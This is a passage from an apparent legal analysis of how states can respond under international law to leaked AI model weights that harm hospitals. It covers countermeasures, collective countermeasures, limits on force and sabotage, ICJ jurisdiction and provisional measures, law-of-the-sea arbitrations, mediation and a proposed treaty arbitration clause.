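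Under Article 53, countermeasures must end as soon as the host state has ended any continuing breach and made reparation. They must stop earlier if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. An arbitral tribunal counts only once it has been constituted, which may take time. If the host state then ignores the court or tribunal's orders or rejects its final decision, the injured state may resume countermeasures. Under that rule, Britain could have taken countermeasures when Albania refused to pay in 1949.

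Countermeasures give a host state a reason to accept a court's jurisdiction. If the state's duty was simply to prevent theft, the breach would probably be over already, so submitting the case to a court would halt the countermeasures. If a treaty required the state to contain the leak, the countermeasures could continue during the case for as long as it did nothing to contain it.

### How tribunals have judged proportionality

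Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. Two disputes, neither involving computers, show how much the results of this test can vary.

In the Air Services arbitration of 1978, the United States complained that France had refused to let Pan Am switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. It responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This was economically rather harsher than the French refusal, but the tribunal found that it did not appear clearly disproportionate. The majority considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had built its air transport policy on agreements with many other countries. The arbitrators admitted that their assessment was very approximate. One of them, Paul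 Reuter, accepted the legal test but had serious doubts about whether the American measures met it.

In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river to run a version of the project on its own territory. In 1997 the ICJ held that Hungary had breached the treaty but that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure. The Court found the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the riverside ecology. It therefore did not decide whether the diversion also had to be reversible.

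Suspending a data treaty looks more like the American measure, since it interrupts commercial rights that the injured state can later restore. The Danube case would be the closer comparison if the two states had built a data centre together and the injured state seized all of it.

The cost of a countermeasure also grows with time. If the suspension cost the host state's companies $50 million a month, the total would exceed the hospitals' $400 million loss in the ninth month. If only $180 million of that loss were recoverable, the total would exceed the recoverable amount in the fourth month. Air Services suggests that passing either point would not automatically make the suspension unlawful, but the injured state would find it harder to justify as the cost grew.

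The International Law Commission thinks it highly unlikely that an injured state could properly use countermeasures to obtain satisfaction, such as an apology, from a state that had ended its breach and offered compensation.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

An injured state decides for itself whether the host state has broken the law, but acts at its own risk. If a tribunal later finds that there was no breach, the countermeasure was itself a breach, even if the state that took it made an honest mistake. The International Law Commission rejects the view that the Air Services award excuses such mistakes. The tribunal in that case remarked that each state establishes its own legal situation for itself, but the Commission points out that the tribunal did find a French breach and never decided that an unjustified belief would have been enough.

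In the invented case, the injured state could be wrong about whether the host state had any duty, whether the host state's precautions were unreasonable, or whether the attackers used the stolen model. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes one standard of proof under which factual claims must be "substantially more likely than not" to be true. ComplexDiscovery reports that NATO allies agree international law does not oblige a state to disclose its evidence when it blames another for a cyber operation. But a state that kept its evidence secret might struggle to defend its countermeasures before a tribunal. If the injured state had suspended the data treaty for six months and lost the case, it could owe compensation for a $300 million loss.

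Countermeasures may be unlawful even when the breach is certain. Suppose the host state fixes its security, apologises and meets its other obligations, but refuses to pay compensation because it denies that the breach caused the loss. If a tribunal agrees that better security would not have stopped the theft, the host state owed no compensation, and any countermeasures taken after it had met its other obligations were unlawful. The injured state could have refused chip licences on the same evidence without this risk, provided no treaty guaranteed them.

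### What pressure can still achieve after a leak

Countermeasures cannot bring the weights back, but Article 49 allows an injured state to use them to secure reparation as well as to end a breach. The International Law Commission explains that if states could use countermeasures only to end a breach, a responsible state could escape them once its wrongful act was over, however serious the act and even if it refused all redress.

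An injured state could use countermeasures to press for compensation or for help in tracing the copies. It could also press the host state to fix the flaw the auditor reported, if the failure to fix it is still a breach. That may be the most useful aim, because the developer is probably training a more capable model, which a thief could steal in the same way.

### Deleting the stolen copies

Some governments would rather destroy the copies of the weights than seek compensation. Whether a cyber operation to destroy them would be lawful depends on where the copies are and what else the operation damages.

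A very limited deletion might not need a legal justification. According to ComplexDiscovery, most NATO allies treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can breach, but would not count operations with negligible effects as breaches. Britain, with some American support, regards sovereignty as a guiding principle rather than a rule. On the British view, deleting one stolen file from a foreign server might break no rule if it did not amount to force or coercive interference in the other state's affairs, though the state hosting the server would very likely disagree.

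If the deletion does violate sovereignty, the injured state could try to justify it as a countermeasure against a host state with copies on its own territory. Reversibility would be a fairly small obstacle, because the host state has no right to stolen copies and the developer still has the original. Purpose is a bigger obstacle, because a countermeasure is supposed to induce the host state to meet its obligations, whereas a deletion removes the copies without the host state having to act. The injured state might answer that the host state was refusing to contain the leak as a treaty required, and that urgent measures to preserve its own rights were therefore lawful.

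After mines damaged British destroyers in the Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ rejected Britain's claim of self-help and declared that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its duty to warn the ships. An injured state that entered the host state's servers would have to explain why its case was different.

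Copies on a third state's servers are harder to reach lawfully because a countermeasure against the host state does not excuse a breach of the third state's rights. The simplest solution is to ask the third state to delete the copies or consent to the operation. If the third state knew that criminals were using the servers to attack hospitals and did nothing, it might have breached the Corfu Channel rule, and the injured state could consider countermeasures against it for that separate breach. If an intelligence service stole the weights, the injured state would need to prove a wrongful act by that service's government, most plausibly its part in the attack on the hospitals.

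Necessity is another possible excuse, and it does not require a breach by the state that owns the servers. Slovenia would allow a cyber operation that is the only way to protect an essential interest, such as the population's health, from grave and imminent peril. The operation must not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected state, and the state carrying it out must not have contributed to the emergency. A government might meet this test if it knew that an attack on its hospitals was about to come from one server. If the gang had copies of the weights elsewhere, the government could hardly show that deleting one copy would remove the danger.

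Only states may take countermeasures, so none of these rules gives the developer a right to break into foreign servers itself. *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* (Roussey, 2026) argues that letting private actors "hack back" is unacceptable from France's perspective and that other countries should not allow it either.

### Countermeasures by states that were not injured

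A state that suffered no loss may still want to help, especially if the injured state has little leverage. Article 54 preserves its right to take "lawful measures" but does not specify whether those include countermeasures. In 2001 the International Law Commission found too little practice to recognise a right of non-injured states to take countermeasures, and left the question to later development.

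Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, separates two arguments for countermeasures by uninjured states that governments often confuse. The first is that if the host state owed the duty to all states, or to a group of them, any of those states may respond. The second is that an uninjured state may respond at the injured state's request, whatever the duty was. By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, but only 11 had addressed countermeasures by uninjured states. The table follows Delerue's reading of those positions and adds Switzerland's later statement on state responsibility in general.

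| State | Because of the nature of the duty | At the injured state's request |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia (2019 and 2021) | Not addressed | Advocated in 2019, treated as lawful in 2021 |
| France (2019) | Not addressed | Unlawful |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not addressed | Open to it in limited circumstances |
| Canada (2022) | Not addressed | Too little support in practice to call it lawful |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Unclear | Unclear |
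| Poland (2022) | Lawful | Not addressed |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Lawful | Lawful |
| Ireland (2023) | Lawful in limited circumstances | Lawful in limited circumstances |
| Denmark (2023) | Open to it | Unclear |
| Austria (2024) | Lawful | Not addressed separately |
| Colombia (2025) | Lawful | Not addressed |
| Switzerland (2025) | Lawful | Unclear |

Switzerland (2025) told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that customary law had developed since 2001 and that collective countermeasures were now permissible, particularly when a state breaches an obligation to the international community as a whole. In the same debate, the United States said that the ILC Articles had provided useful guidance and that states still held a range of views (Thornton, 2025, *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*). The committee set up a working group to consider whether to turn the Articles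 into a convention (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal)*). A convention could settle whether collective countermeasures are lawful, which Article 54 leaves open, but governments would first have to agree on it.

Slovenia's paper does not address the question. Most governments have no published position on international law in cyberspace. Only 37 states had published one by October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

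The support is less useful for weights than the table suggests. Poland and Ireland mainly have in mind violations of peremptory norms, which are rules that no state may depart from, such as the ban on aggression. Carelessness with a company's weights is far less serious than aggression. Austria adds that cyber activities would rarely breach an obligation owed to the whole international community. Unless a treaty declared weight security a common interest of its parties, an ally would probably have to rely on the injured state's request, which few governments clearly accept as a basis for countermeasures.

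The main judicial authority also weighs against countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured. In 1986 the ICJ considered American operations against Nicaragua, which the United States defended as help for Nicaragua's neighbours. The court held that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by the states that were their victims. Delerue points out that the American operations involved force, which complicated the issue, and cites James Crawford's argument that the result might have been different if the neighbours had asked for help. Both points narrow the judgment, but neither makes it authority for allowing such countermeasures.

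States that were not themselves injured have sometimes acted as if they had the right to take countermeasures. In 1982, members of the European Community and several other countries imposed trade sanctions on Argentina at Britain's request, after Argentina had taken control of part of the Falkland Islands. In 1998, Britain banned Yugoslav flights over the crisis in Kosovo without giving the year's notice that its aviation treaty required. The British government said that President Milošević had forfeited the right to that notice on "moral and political grounds". Explanations like this make the practice weak evidence of customary international law, because they appeal to morals and politics rather than law.

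Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025), in *Police Your Own*, would extend the right to cases where a state is unwilling or unable to police its own networks. They borrow the idea from the law of self-defence, where some governments use it to justify strikes on armed groups abroad. They argue that when allies can intervene only in collective self-defence, a victim has a reason to describe an incident as aggressively as possible to get their help. This concern is fair. A government that ignores an audit might well count as unwilling, but a powerful state could use the idea to punish rivals whose security it considered poor.

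Allies can help the injured state before this argument is settled. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, concludes that a state that is not directly or indirectly injured may not take countermeasures in support of another, but may help the injured state take its own if the help breaks no other rule. The ally could supply technical experts or evidence about the attackers' servers. Jackson and Paddeu (2024), in *Countermeasures of others*, note that such cooperation may already happen in private. Allies can also use retorsion. If several chip-producing countries refused to license exports that no treaty required, they could put more pressure on the host state than the injured state could by suspending its data treaty.

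### China and Russia

China has published a position on international rules in cyberspace, but Delerue notes that it does not address countermeasures. In a UN debate in 2017, a Chinese representative urged countries discussing how international law applies in cyberspace to "avoid introducing force, deterrence and countermeasures into cyberspace". The stated aim was to prevent an arms race and reduce the risk of conflict. EU Cyber Direct describes China as generally reluctant to specify how existing law, including the law of state responsibility, applies to cyber operations. Chinese scholars have been more willing to discuss the subject, and some wrote a report with European colleagues, *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), but they did not speak for their government.

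Russia and China are closer to a common position on sanctions. *Joint Statement on Unilateral Coercive Measures at the Third Committee* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) lists Russia among the 28 states for which China spoke. *Unilateral coercive measures opposed* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the group called for the immediate and complete removal of such measures and described them as a major source of instability. Both governments would probably call a coordinated refusal to supply chips a unilateral coercive measure, even if it broke no treaty. Their objection would not by itself make the refusal unlawful, but it suggests that they would contest the pressure as well as the breach.

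At a UN cyber meeting in February 2025, China and Russia called for new legal instruments, while Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient, according to Digital Watch. China and Russia might therefore accept a treaty that set out responses to a leak more readily than a Western claim that custom already allowed them. China's response to a leak abroad that damaged Chinese hospitals is harder to predict. It has opposed countermeasures in cyberspace, but it could still suspend a trade promise and argue that this was a different matter.

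### Force and the argument for sabotage

Article 50 bars forcible countermeasures because the UN Charter bans states from using or threatening force against one another, and the General Assembly declared in 1970 that states must refrain from forcible reprisals. An injured state could not lawfully bomb the data centre from which the weights leaked, even if the host state refused every demand.

A cyber operation can also count as force if its effects are serious enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) reports that a growing number of states would count an operation as force even if it causes no physical damage, provided its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Buchan thinks impairing computer systems or deleting data can cross that threshold. Disabling a data centre on which a country's hospitals and banks depended might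 well do so, though deleting a single stolen file probably would not.

The main exception to the ban on using force is self-defence against an armed attack. Slovenia would treat a cyber operation that seriously injures or kills a number of people as an armed attack, so a ransomware attack that killed many patients might qualify. But the attacker would be the gang behind it, or the state that directed the gang, so a host state's mere failure to guard the weights would not justify force against that state.

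These limits conflict with a prominent strategic proposal. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain a decisive advantage through AI, and that this prospect could deter such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage they envisage ranges from covert cyber operations to physical attacks on data centres. The paper also urges governments to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

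Sabotaging an AI project would fail almost every requirement for a lawful countermeasure. No general rule forbids a state to build a very capable model, so there would usually be no prior breach. A state acting covertly would also skip the required demand for compliance and offer to negotiate, and destroying a project would be hard to reverse. A leak may involve a breach, but destroying the developer's next model would not induce the host state to compensate the hospitals. A physical attack would fall outside the law of countermeasures.

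Supporters of the strategy can reply that it is mainly a prediction of what states will do. States already spy on and sabotage one another, and the ILC Articles would not stop a government that feared for its survival. That may be true, but the law would still affect what happened next. The sabotaged state could demand reparation and take countermeasures of its own. If the sabotage amounted to an armed attack, it could respond with force. The United States might respond with force to less severe sabotage than other states would because, according to ComplexDiscovery, it does not distinguish between a use of force and the graver category of armed attack.

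The argument that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous does not entitle rivals to act first either. Some states accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack, and rivals would be guessing at how the owner would use it. Necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, and several states, including Slovenia, give the ban on force that status. Necessity might excuse a minor cyber intrusion in an emergency, but the strategy depends on rivals being able to do serious damage.

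States could agree on tougher responses in advance, such as the "Protective Actions" in one draft AI treaty. But the International Law Commission notes that even a treaty cannot authorise responses that violate peremptory norms. The UN Security Council can authorise force to maintain international peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto a proposal. They include the United States and China, where many leading AI developers are based.

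## The International Court of Justice, arbitration and mediation

An international court can decide a claim against a state only if that state has consented. A government may consent in advance, in a treaty or a general declaration, or it may agree to a single case. This requirement would stop most claims over leaked weights at the outset. No treaty on weight security sends disputes to a tribunal, and neither the United States nor China, which host most of the leading AI developers, accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

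### Declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction

Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, known as the optional clause, allows a state to accept the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed 74 acceptances in July 2024. Iceland also accepted in February 2026, according to *Statute of the International Court of Justice* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl.

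Most declarations contain exceptions, called reservations. The table shows the positions of ten states with a stake in AI, and which of their terms would matter in a dispute over weights.

| State | Accepts jurisdiction | Relevant terms or history |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Ended its acceptance in 1985 |
| China | No | Refused in 1972 to recognise a 1946 declaration by the previous government |
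| Russia | No | Has no declaration |
| France | No | Ended its acceptance in 1974 |
| South Korea | No | Has no declaration |
| United Kingdom | Yes (2017) | Excludes claims by present and former Commonwealth members; requires six months' notice of a claim |
| Canada | Yes (2023) | Excludes claims by Commonwealth members; requires six months' notice of a claim |
| India | Yes (2019) | Excludes national security measures, claims by present and former Commonwealth members, and most disputes under multilateral treaties unless every party to the treaty joins the case |
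| Germany | Yes (2008) | Excludes disputes connected with military use of German territory or with German forces abroad |
| Japan | Yes (2015) | Has no security exception |

Of these ten, Japan would be the easiest to sue. Germany would be harder if its armed forces used the data centre from which the weights leaked.

The British and Canadian declarations require an injured state to give six months' notice before it files a claim, but both governments may change their declarations with immediate effect. Either could use the notice period to exclude disputes about AI. All five states that accept jurisdiction also exclude claims by a state that made its own declaration less than 12 months before filing, so a state that made one only after an attack on its hospitals would have to wait 12 months to sue any of them.

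A respondent may also rely on the claimant's reservations. In the Norwegian Loans case of 1957, Norway defeated a French claim by invoking an exception France had written to protect itself. If the damaged hospitals were in India, the host state could try to use India's national security exception in the same way.

Governments have tended to withdraw or narrow their acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction after being sued over a security matter. France ended its acceptance months after Australia and New Zealand sued over French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States did so while Nicaragua was suing it over American support for armed rebels. In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed claims against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court dismissed those three cases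 in 2016, and Britain added an exception for nuclear weapons disputes the following year.

### Treaty clauses and agreement to a single case

A compromissory clause in a treaty can give the Court jurisdiction even over states that have made no declaration. The Jerusalem Post's *What is the International Court of Justice?* reports that more than 300 treaties give the Court jurisdiction. None appears to require states to secure model weights, so a claimant would have to argue that the leak breached some other treaty obligation.

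Ukraine's case against Russia suggests how such a claim might fare. Ukraine sued in 2022 under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had used a false accusation of genocide to justify its invasion. Two years later, the Court held that the convention did not give it jurisdiction over the invasion, and kept only the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the east of the country.

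The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is more relevant. It provides for negotiation, then arbitration, and then the ICJ if the states cannot organise arbitration within six months. But parties can opt out of that procedure, and their main duties under the convention are to criminalise hacking and help other states investigate it. An injured state might use the convention against a host state that refused to hand over server records, but probably not against one that had ignored an audit.

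Two states can also send a dispute to the Court by special agreement after it arises, as Hungary and Slovakia did over the Danube dams. The agreement can limit what the judges decide. For example, if a host state admitted poor security but denied causing the losses, the two states could ask the judges to rule only on causation.

Finally, a claimant can file without the other state's consent and invite it to agree. The International Court of Justice's handbook (2019) explains that, since 1978, the Court has sent such an application to the other state but has not listed it as a case or taken any further step unless that state accepts. France accepted the Court's jurisdiction over claims filed by the Republic of the Congo in 2002 and Djibouti in 2006. The United States and China did not accept the Marshall Islands' applications, and either would probably ignore a claim about weights too. Still,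 filing costs little and puts the complaint on record.

### The hospital claim before the Court

If both the host state and the state with the damaged hospitals have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and no exception applies, the injured state should first send the host state a formal written claim. The Marshall Islands lost in 2016 because the Court found no dispute to decide. The Marshall Islands had not shown that the three governments knew, or must have known, that it was accusing them of a breach.

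The injured state would have little trouble establishing standing, the right to bring the claim, because its own hospitals suffered the damage. An unharmed state would need a treaty that protected a common interest. The Gambia relied on such an interest when it sued Myanmar, which had not injured it, over the persecution of the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the International Court of Justice allowed the case to proceed because all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide.

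In its final judgment, in November 2026, the Court ordered Myanmar to compensate the Rohingya, according to IIMM's *ICJ*, a case summary by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. A state that was not itself injured had won compensation for the victims, as Article 48 of the ILC Articles allows. Under a suitably worded weight-security treaty, an ally could do the same for a small state that could not afford years of litigation.

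#### Urgent orders

The injured state could ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. The Court can grant them only if it appears to have jurisdiction, the claimed rights are plausible, and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm to those rights. A claim based only on customary international law might fail the plausibility test because states disagree about whether any duty to secure weights exists.

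The Gambia waited 73 days for the Court to order provisional measures against Myanmar. In the LaGrand case, the Court acted within about a day of Germany's request, but the United States executed Walter LaGrand anyway. Even a day may be too slow to stop a gang from copying model weights, and the order would not bind the gang because it would not be a party to the case. It would be more useful to ask the Court to order the host state to preserve the developer's access logs and the auditor's report, and perhaps to repair the flaw before someone steals the next model. In 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence, and in 2026 it found that Myanmar had breached that order.

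An order could achieve more if a government had the copy and had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers seized documents and electronic data from the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia. Timor-Leste sued, and in March 2014 the Court ordered Australia to seal the material and not to use it against Timor-Leste. Australia returned it the following year. But an intelligence service could keep a copy of stolen weights without anyone finding out.

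#### Secret evidence

Much of the evidence would be secret. The host state and its developer would hold the logs, and the injured state's only evidence that the attackers had used the stolen model might be intercepted messages. The Court can hold closed hearings, but it has no established procedure for showing evidence to the judges while withholding it from the other side. The injured state might therefore have to choose between exposing an intelligence source and leaving out its best evidence.

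The Court can ask a government for documents but cannot punish a refusal. In Corfu Channel, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. Because Albania controlled the territory and the evidence there, the judges let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The Court also sent naval experts to inspect the coast, and they concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines.

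A court could appoint security engineers to do similar work at a data centre. They could establish whether the thief had used the flaw identified in the audit report and whether a routine repair would have closed it. Independent findings also helped the applicant in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). The International Court of Justice gave considerable weight to witness statements and reports from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, and considered Myanmar's failure to co-operate when assessing the evidence.

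#### Judgment and time

On the merits, the injured state would have to prove the duty, the breach and the link to its losses. The Myanmar judgment offers some help with the breach. According to *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026), the judges held that Myanmar had failed to act on a serious risk of genocide that it knew or should have known about. The ignored audit could help prove that the host state had similar knowledge.

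The judgment may also bear on whether poor security is a breach before any theft. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads it as recognising that a state may breach the duty to prevent genocide when there is a serious risk of it. If that is right, the Court has departed somewhat from its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case. But genocide had taken place in Myanmar, and judges might not extend an earlier trigger from a crime as grave as genocide to a company's computer security.

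Verfassungsblog's *Remedies as the Real Test in The Gambia v Myanmar* (2026), written before the judgment, warned that the Court might find a breach but offer little beyond a declaration and general exhortations. The judges gave fairly specific orders, telling Myanmar to investigate suspects, allow displaced Rohingya to return safely, and report within two years on restitution and compensation. A host state could face a similar order to report on its security repairs, which would be stricter than the promise the Court accepted from the United States in LaGrand.

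An ICJ judgment is final and cannot be appealed, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Getting one takes a long time. The Gambia filed in November 2019, won on jurisdiction in July 2022 and received judgment seven years after filing, by nine votes to six. The Court left the amount of compensation for a later phase. At that pace, a claim over the hospitals filed in January 2027 would clear objections to jurisdiction in late 2029 and reach judgment in early 2034, with the $400 million still to be decided. A simpler case could move faster, but not fast enough for the judgment to affect the spread of the weights.

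### If the thief is an absent state

In the variant, where a third state's intelligence service stole the weights, the host state could also object that the Court will not decide a case if an absent state's legal responsibility would be the very subject of the decision. The Court applied this rule in the Monetary Gold case in 1954. Italy claimed looted gold because Albania had nationalised a largely Italian-owned bank. The Court declined to rule on that claim because it would first have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to the case.

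In 1992 the Court allowed Nauru to sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had administered the island jointly with Australia. A ruling against Australia might have implications for the other two governments, but the Court did not need to decide their responsibility first. The Court did apply the rule in 1995, when it refused to hear Portugal's claim that Australia had wrongly made a treaty with Indonesia over the seas off East Timor. To rule on that claim, it would first have had to decide whether Indonesia was lawfully in East Timor.

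A claim that the host state ignored its auditor resembles Nauru's case. The judges could find the host state's precautions inadequate without deciding whether the theft was unlawful or which government ordered it. Corfu Channel also supports this, because the Court held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines.

The claimant could still lose this advantage by how it framed the claim. Under the Corfu Channel rule, it would have to show that the host state let someone violate another state's rights. If the only possible violator was the absent intelligence service, the judges might have to rule on that service's conduct first. Accusing the host state of deliberately helping the thief would be even riskier, because one state is responsible for assisting another only if the other's act was wrongful. A claim based on the no-harm rule, or on a treaty duty to prevent theft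 by anyone, would be much safer.

The host state could still argue in its defence that the thief was too capable to stop. The judges could address this argument by assuming an attacker that capable, without naming the government behind the theft.

In a pending case that may clarify the limits, Nicaragua accuses Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel, which is not a party to the case. Germany argues that the Court lacks jurisdiction (AFP, *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case*, 2026), and hearings on its objections ended on 10 September 2026 (McIntyre, *Schrödinger’s Breach*, 2026). *Symposium on Jurisdiction, Responsibility, and Temporality* (Longobardo, 2026) examines how the Monetary Gold rule applies to those objections. If the Court separates Germany's own duty to prevent genocide from the question of whether Israel committed it, states suing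 over leaked weights could make a similar distinction.

### Enforcing a judgment

Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges a state to comply with any ICJ judgment in a case to which it is a party. If it does not, the other party may go to the Security Council, which can recommend or order measures but does not have to. Any permanent member can veto these measures, even if the judgment is against itself. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but that rule does not cover Article 94.

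The United States did so in 1986. Nicaragua had sued two years earlier over the mining of its harbours and American support for the Contra rebels. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States had tried to exclude disputes with Central American states from its declaration. But the declaration required six months' notice of termination, and the Court held the United States to that period. The United States then stopped taking part in the case.

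The Court continued without the United States, as its Statute allows if the judges satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded. In June 1986 it found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it owed reparation. In October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for full compliance. The General Assembly passed a similar resolution, which was not binding. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a change of government, and never received compensation under the judgment.

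A host state without a Security Council veto may have an ally with one. Even so, Nicaragua gained an authoritative ruling that lawyers still cite, and the United States suffered some diplomatic harm for defying it. Myanmar's government called the 2026 ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). It is unclear whether the government will comply.

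### Two arbitrations without the respondent

Arbitration also needs consent, but states can give it in a treaty and set up a procedure that can go ahead even if one of them refuses to take part. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does this for most disputes between its parties. China and Russia both joined it, and each later refused to take part in an arbitration that another state started under the convention.

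The Philippines began arbitration against China in January 2013 over rights in the South China Sea, without asking for damages. China appointed no arbitrator, so the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed the remaining arbitrators. The Philippines also paid China's share of the advance on costs. In July 2016 the arbitrators held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that it had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. China called the award null and void and kept the artificial islands it had built.

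The arbitrators found that China had failed in its due diligence because it knew that Chinese fishing boats were taking endangered species and did not stop them. A tribunal could reason similarly about a government that knew its AI developer was careless with model weights.

The award also shows how a security exception can work. The convention allows states to exclude disputes over military activities, and China had done so, so the arbitrators declined to rule on a stand-off between Chinese ships and a small Philippine military post. But they did rule on China's construction of artificial islands, because China itself had described the work as civilian. A government that promotes its AI companies as ordinary commercial businesses might similarly struggle to argue that a leak from one of them is a military matter.

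The other case began in September 2013, when Russian forces boarded the Arctic Sunrise, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship, after a protest at an Arctic oil platform. They detained the 30 people on board. The Netherlands started an arbitration and, while the arbitrators were still being chosen, obtained an urgent order from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The order required Russia to release the ship and the detainees in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia did not accept the order, but it freed the detainees within weeks and the ship in 2014, under its own legal procedures.

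The arbitrators found in 2015 that Russia had broken the convention, and in 2017 they awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million plus interest. In 2019 Russia agreed to pay €2.7 million to settle. Although Russia had ignored the proceedings, the Netherlands obtained a ruling in less than two years and half the principal in under six. This is encouraging, but the sum was tiny for Russia. An award of $180 million for the hospitals would be a much harder test of a government's willingness to pay, and an order to change its security practices might be even harder to enforce.

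### Advisory opinions

States that cannot sue could ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the ICJ. The Assembly may submit any legal question without the host state's consent, though the Court may decline to answer. An opinion does not bind the host state and cannot award money, but it could help settle whether customary international law requires states to secure weights at all, the point on which most claims would currently fail.

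The UN General Assembly requested the Court's advisory opinion on climate change in March 2023 and received it in July 2025. A general question about states' duties to prevent the theft of dangerous AI models would have a reasonable chance of getting a useful answer, because the Court could apply the due diligence rules it set out for climate harm. A question about one particular leak would look more like a lawsuit brought without the respondent's consent, and the judges would lack much of the evidence.

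Two decisions from 1996 suggest caution about seeking an advisory opinion. The Court refused a request from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons because the question fell outside the organisation's work. A request from a technical UN agency with an interest in AI could fail for the same reason. The Court did answer the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons, but it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. An opinion on model weights could be equally inconclusive if governments described frontier models as vital to national survival.

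### Mediation

A mediator helps two governments reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. One advantage after a leak is that the host state can pay for the hospitals and repair its security without admitting a duty to do either. The discussions can also stay private. Algeria mediated between the United States and Iran during the Tehran hostage crisis, when the two governments would not negotiate directly.

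Since 2025, states have also had the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), which describes itself as the first intergovernmental legal organisation devoted to mediating international disputes. Thirty-three countries, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, signed its founding convention in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025, according to CMS's *Thirty-three countries sign Convention to launch the International Organization for Mediation*. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, says IOMed began operating at the end of August, after China, Nicaragua and Venezuela had ratified the convention. By 20 October, eight countries had ratified it, and Wolters Kluwer's *The IOMed Convention* noted the absence of Europe, India and Singapore.

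IOMed has little record with governments so far. In May 2026 it announced that it had settled a maritime dispute, but the dispute was over a chain of ship-charter contracts, according to CGTN's *Landmark maritime dispute settled via IOMed mediation in Hong Kong* (2026). IOMed (2026) reports that in June it held its first online training for signatory states, on mediation between states. PISM expects it to concentrate on economic and investment matters.

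China might well prefer this forum to a court, since it refused to take part in the South China Sea case. The United States would be unlikely to discuss the security of American AI developers at an organisation that China helped to found and that is based in Hong Kong. For a leak from an American company, a government that both sides trusted would be a more realistic mediator.

### What an arbitration clause would need

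States could consent to dispute settlement in advance through a treaty on weight security, which could avoid several of the problems above. The table sets out one possible clause, which draws on the law of the sea cases and takes account of the weaknesses of an ICJ claim.

| Subject | What the clause would provide |
|---|---|
| Scope | Arbitrators may decide whether a state acted on audit findings, reported a theft and helped to trace copies |
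| Refusal to take part | If a state names no arbitrator within 30 days, an agreed outside official does so, and the case continues |
| Urgent orders | A duty arbitrator can order a state to preserve logs or contain a leak within 72 hours |
| Secret evidence | Security-cleared experts inspect it and report their findings without disclosing the details |
| National security | A state may withhold documents but may not block the case, and arbitrators may draw conclusions from a refusal |
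| Theft by another state | Arbitrators rule only on the host state's precautions and make no finding against an absent government |
| Compensation | The treaty sets a maximum and says who must prove causation |
| Timing | Arbitrators decide within 12 months of their appointment |

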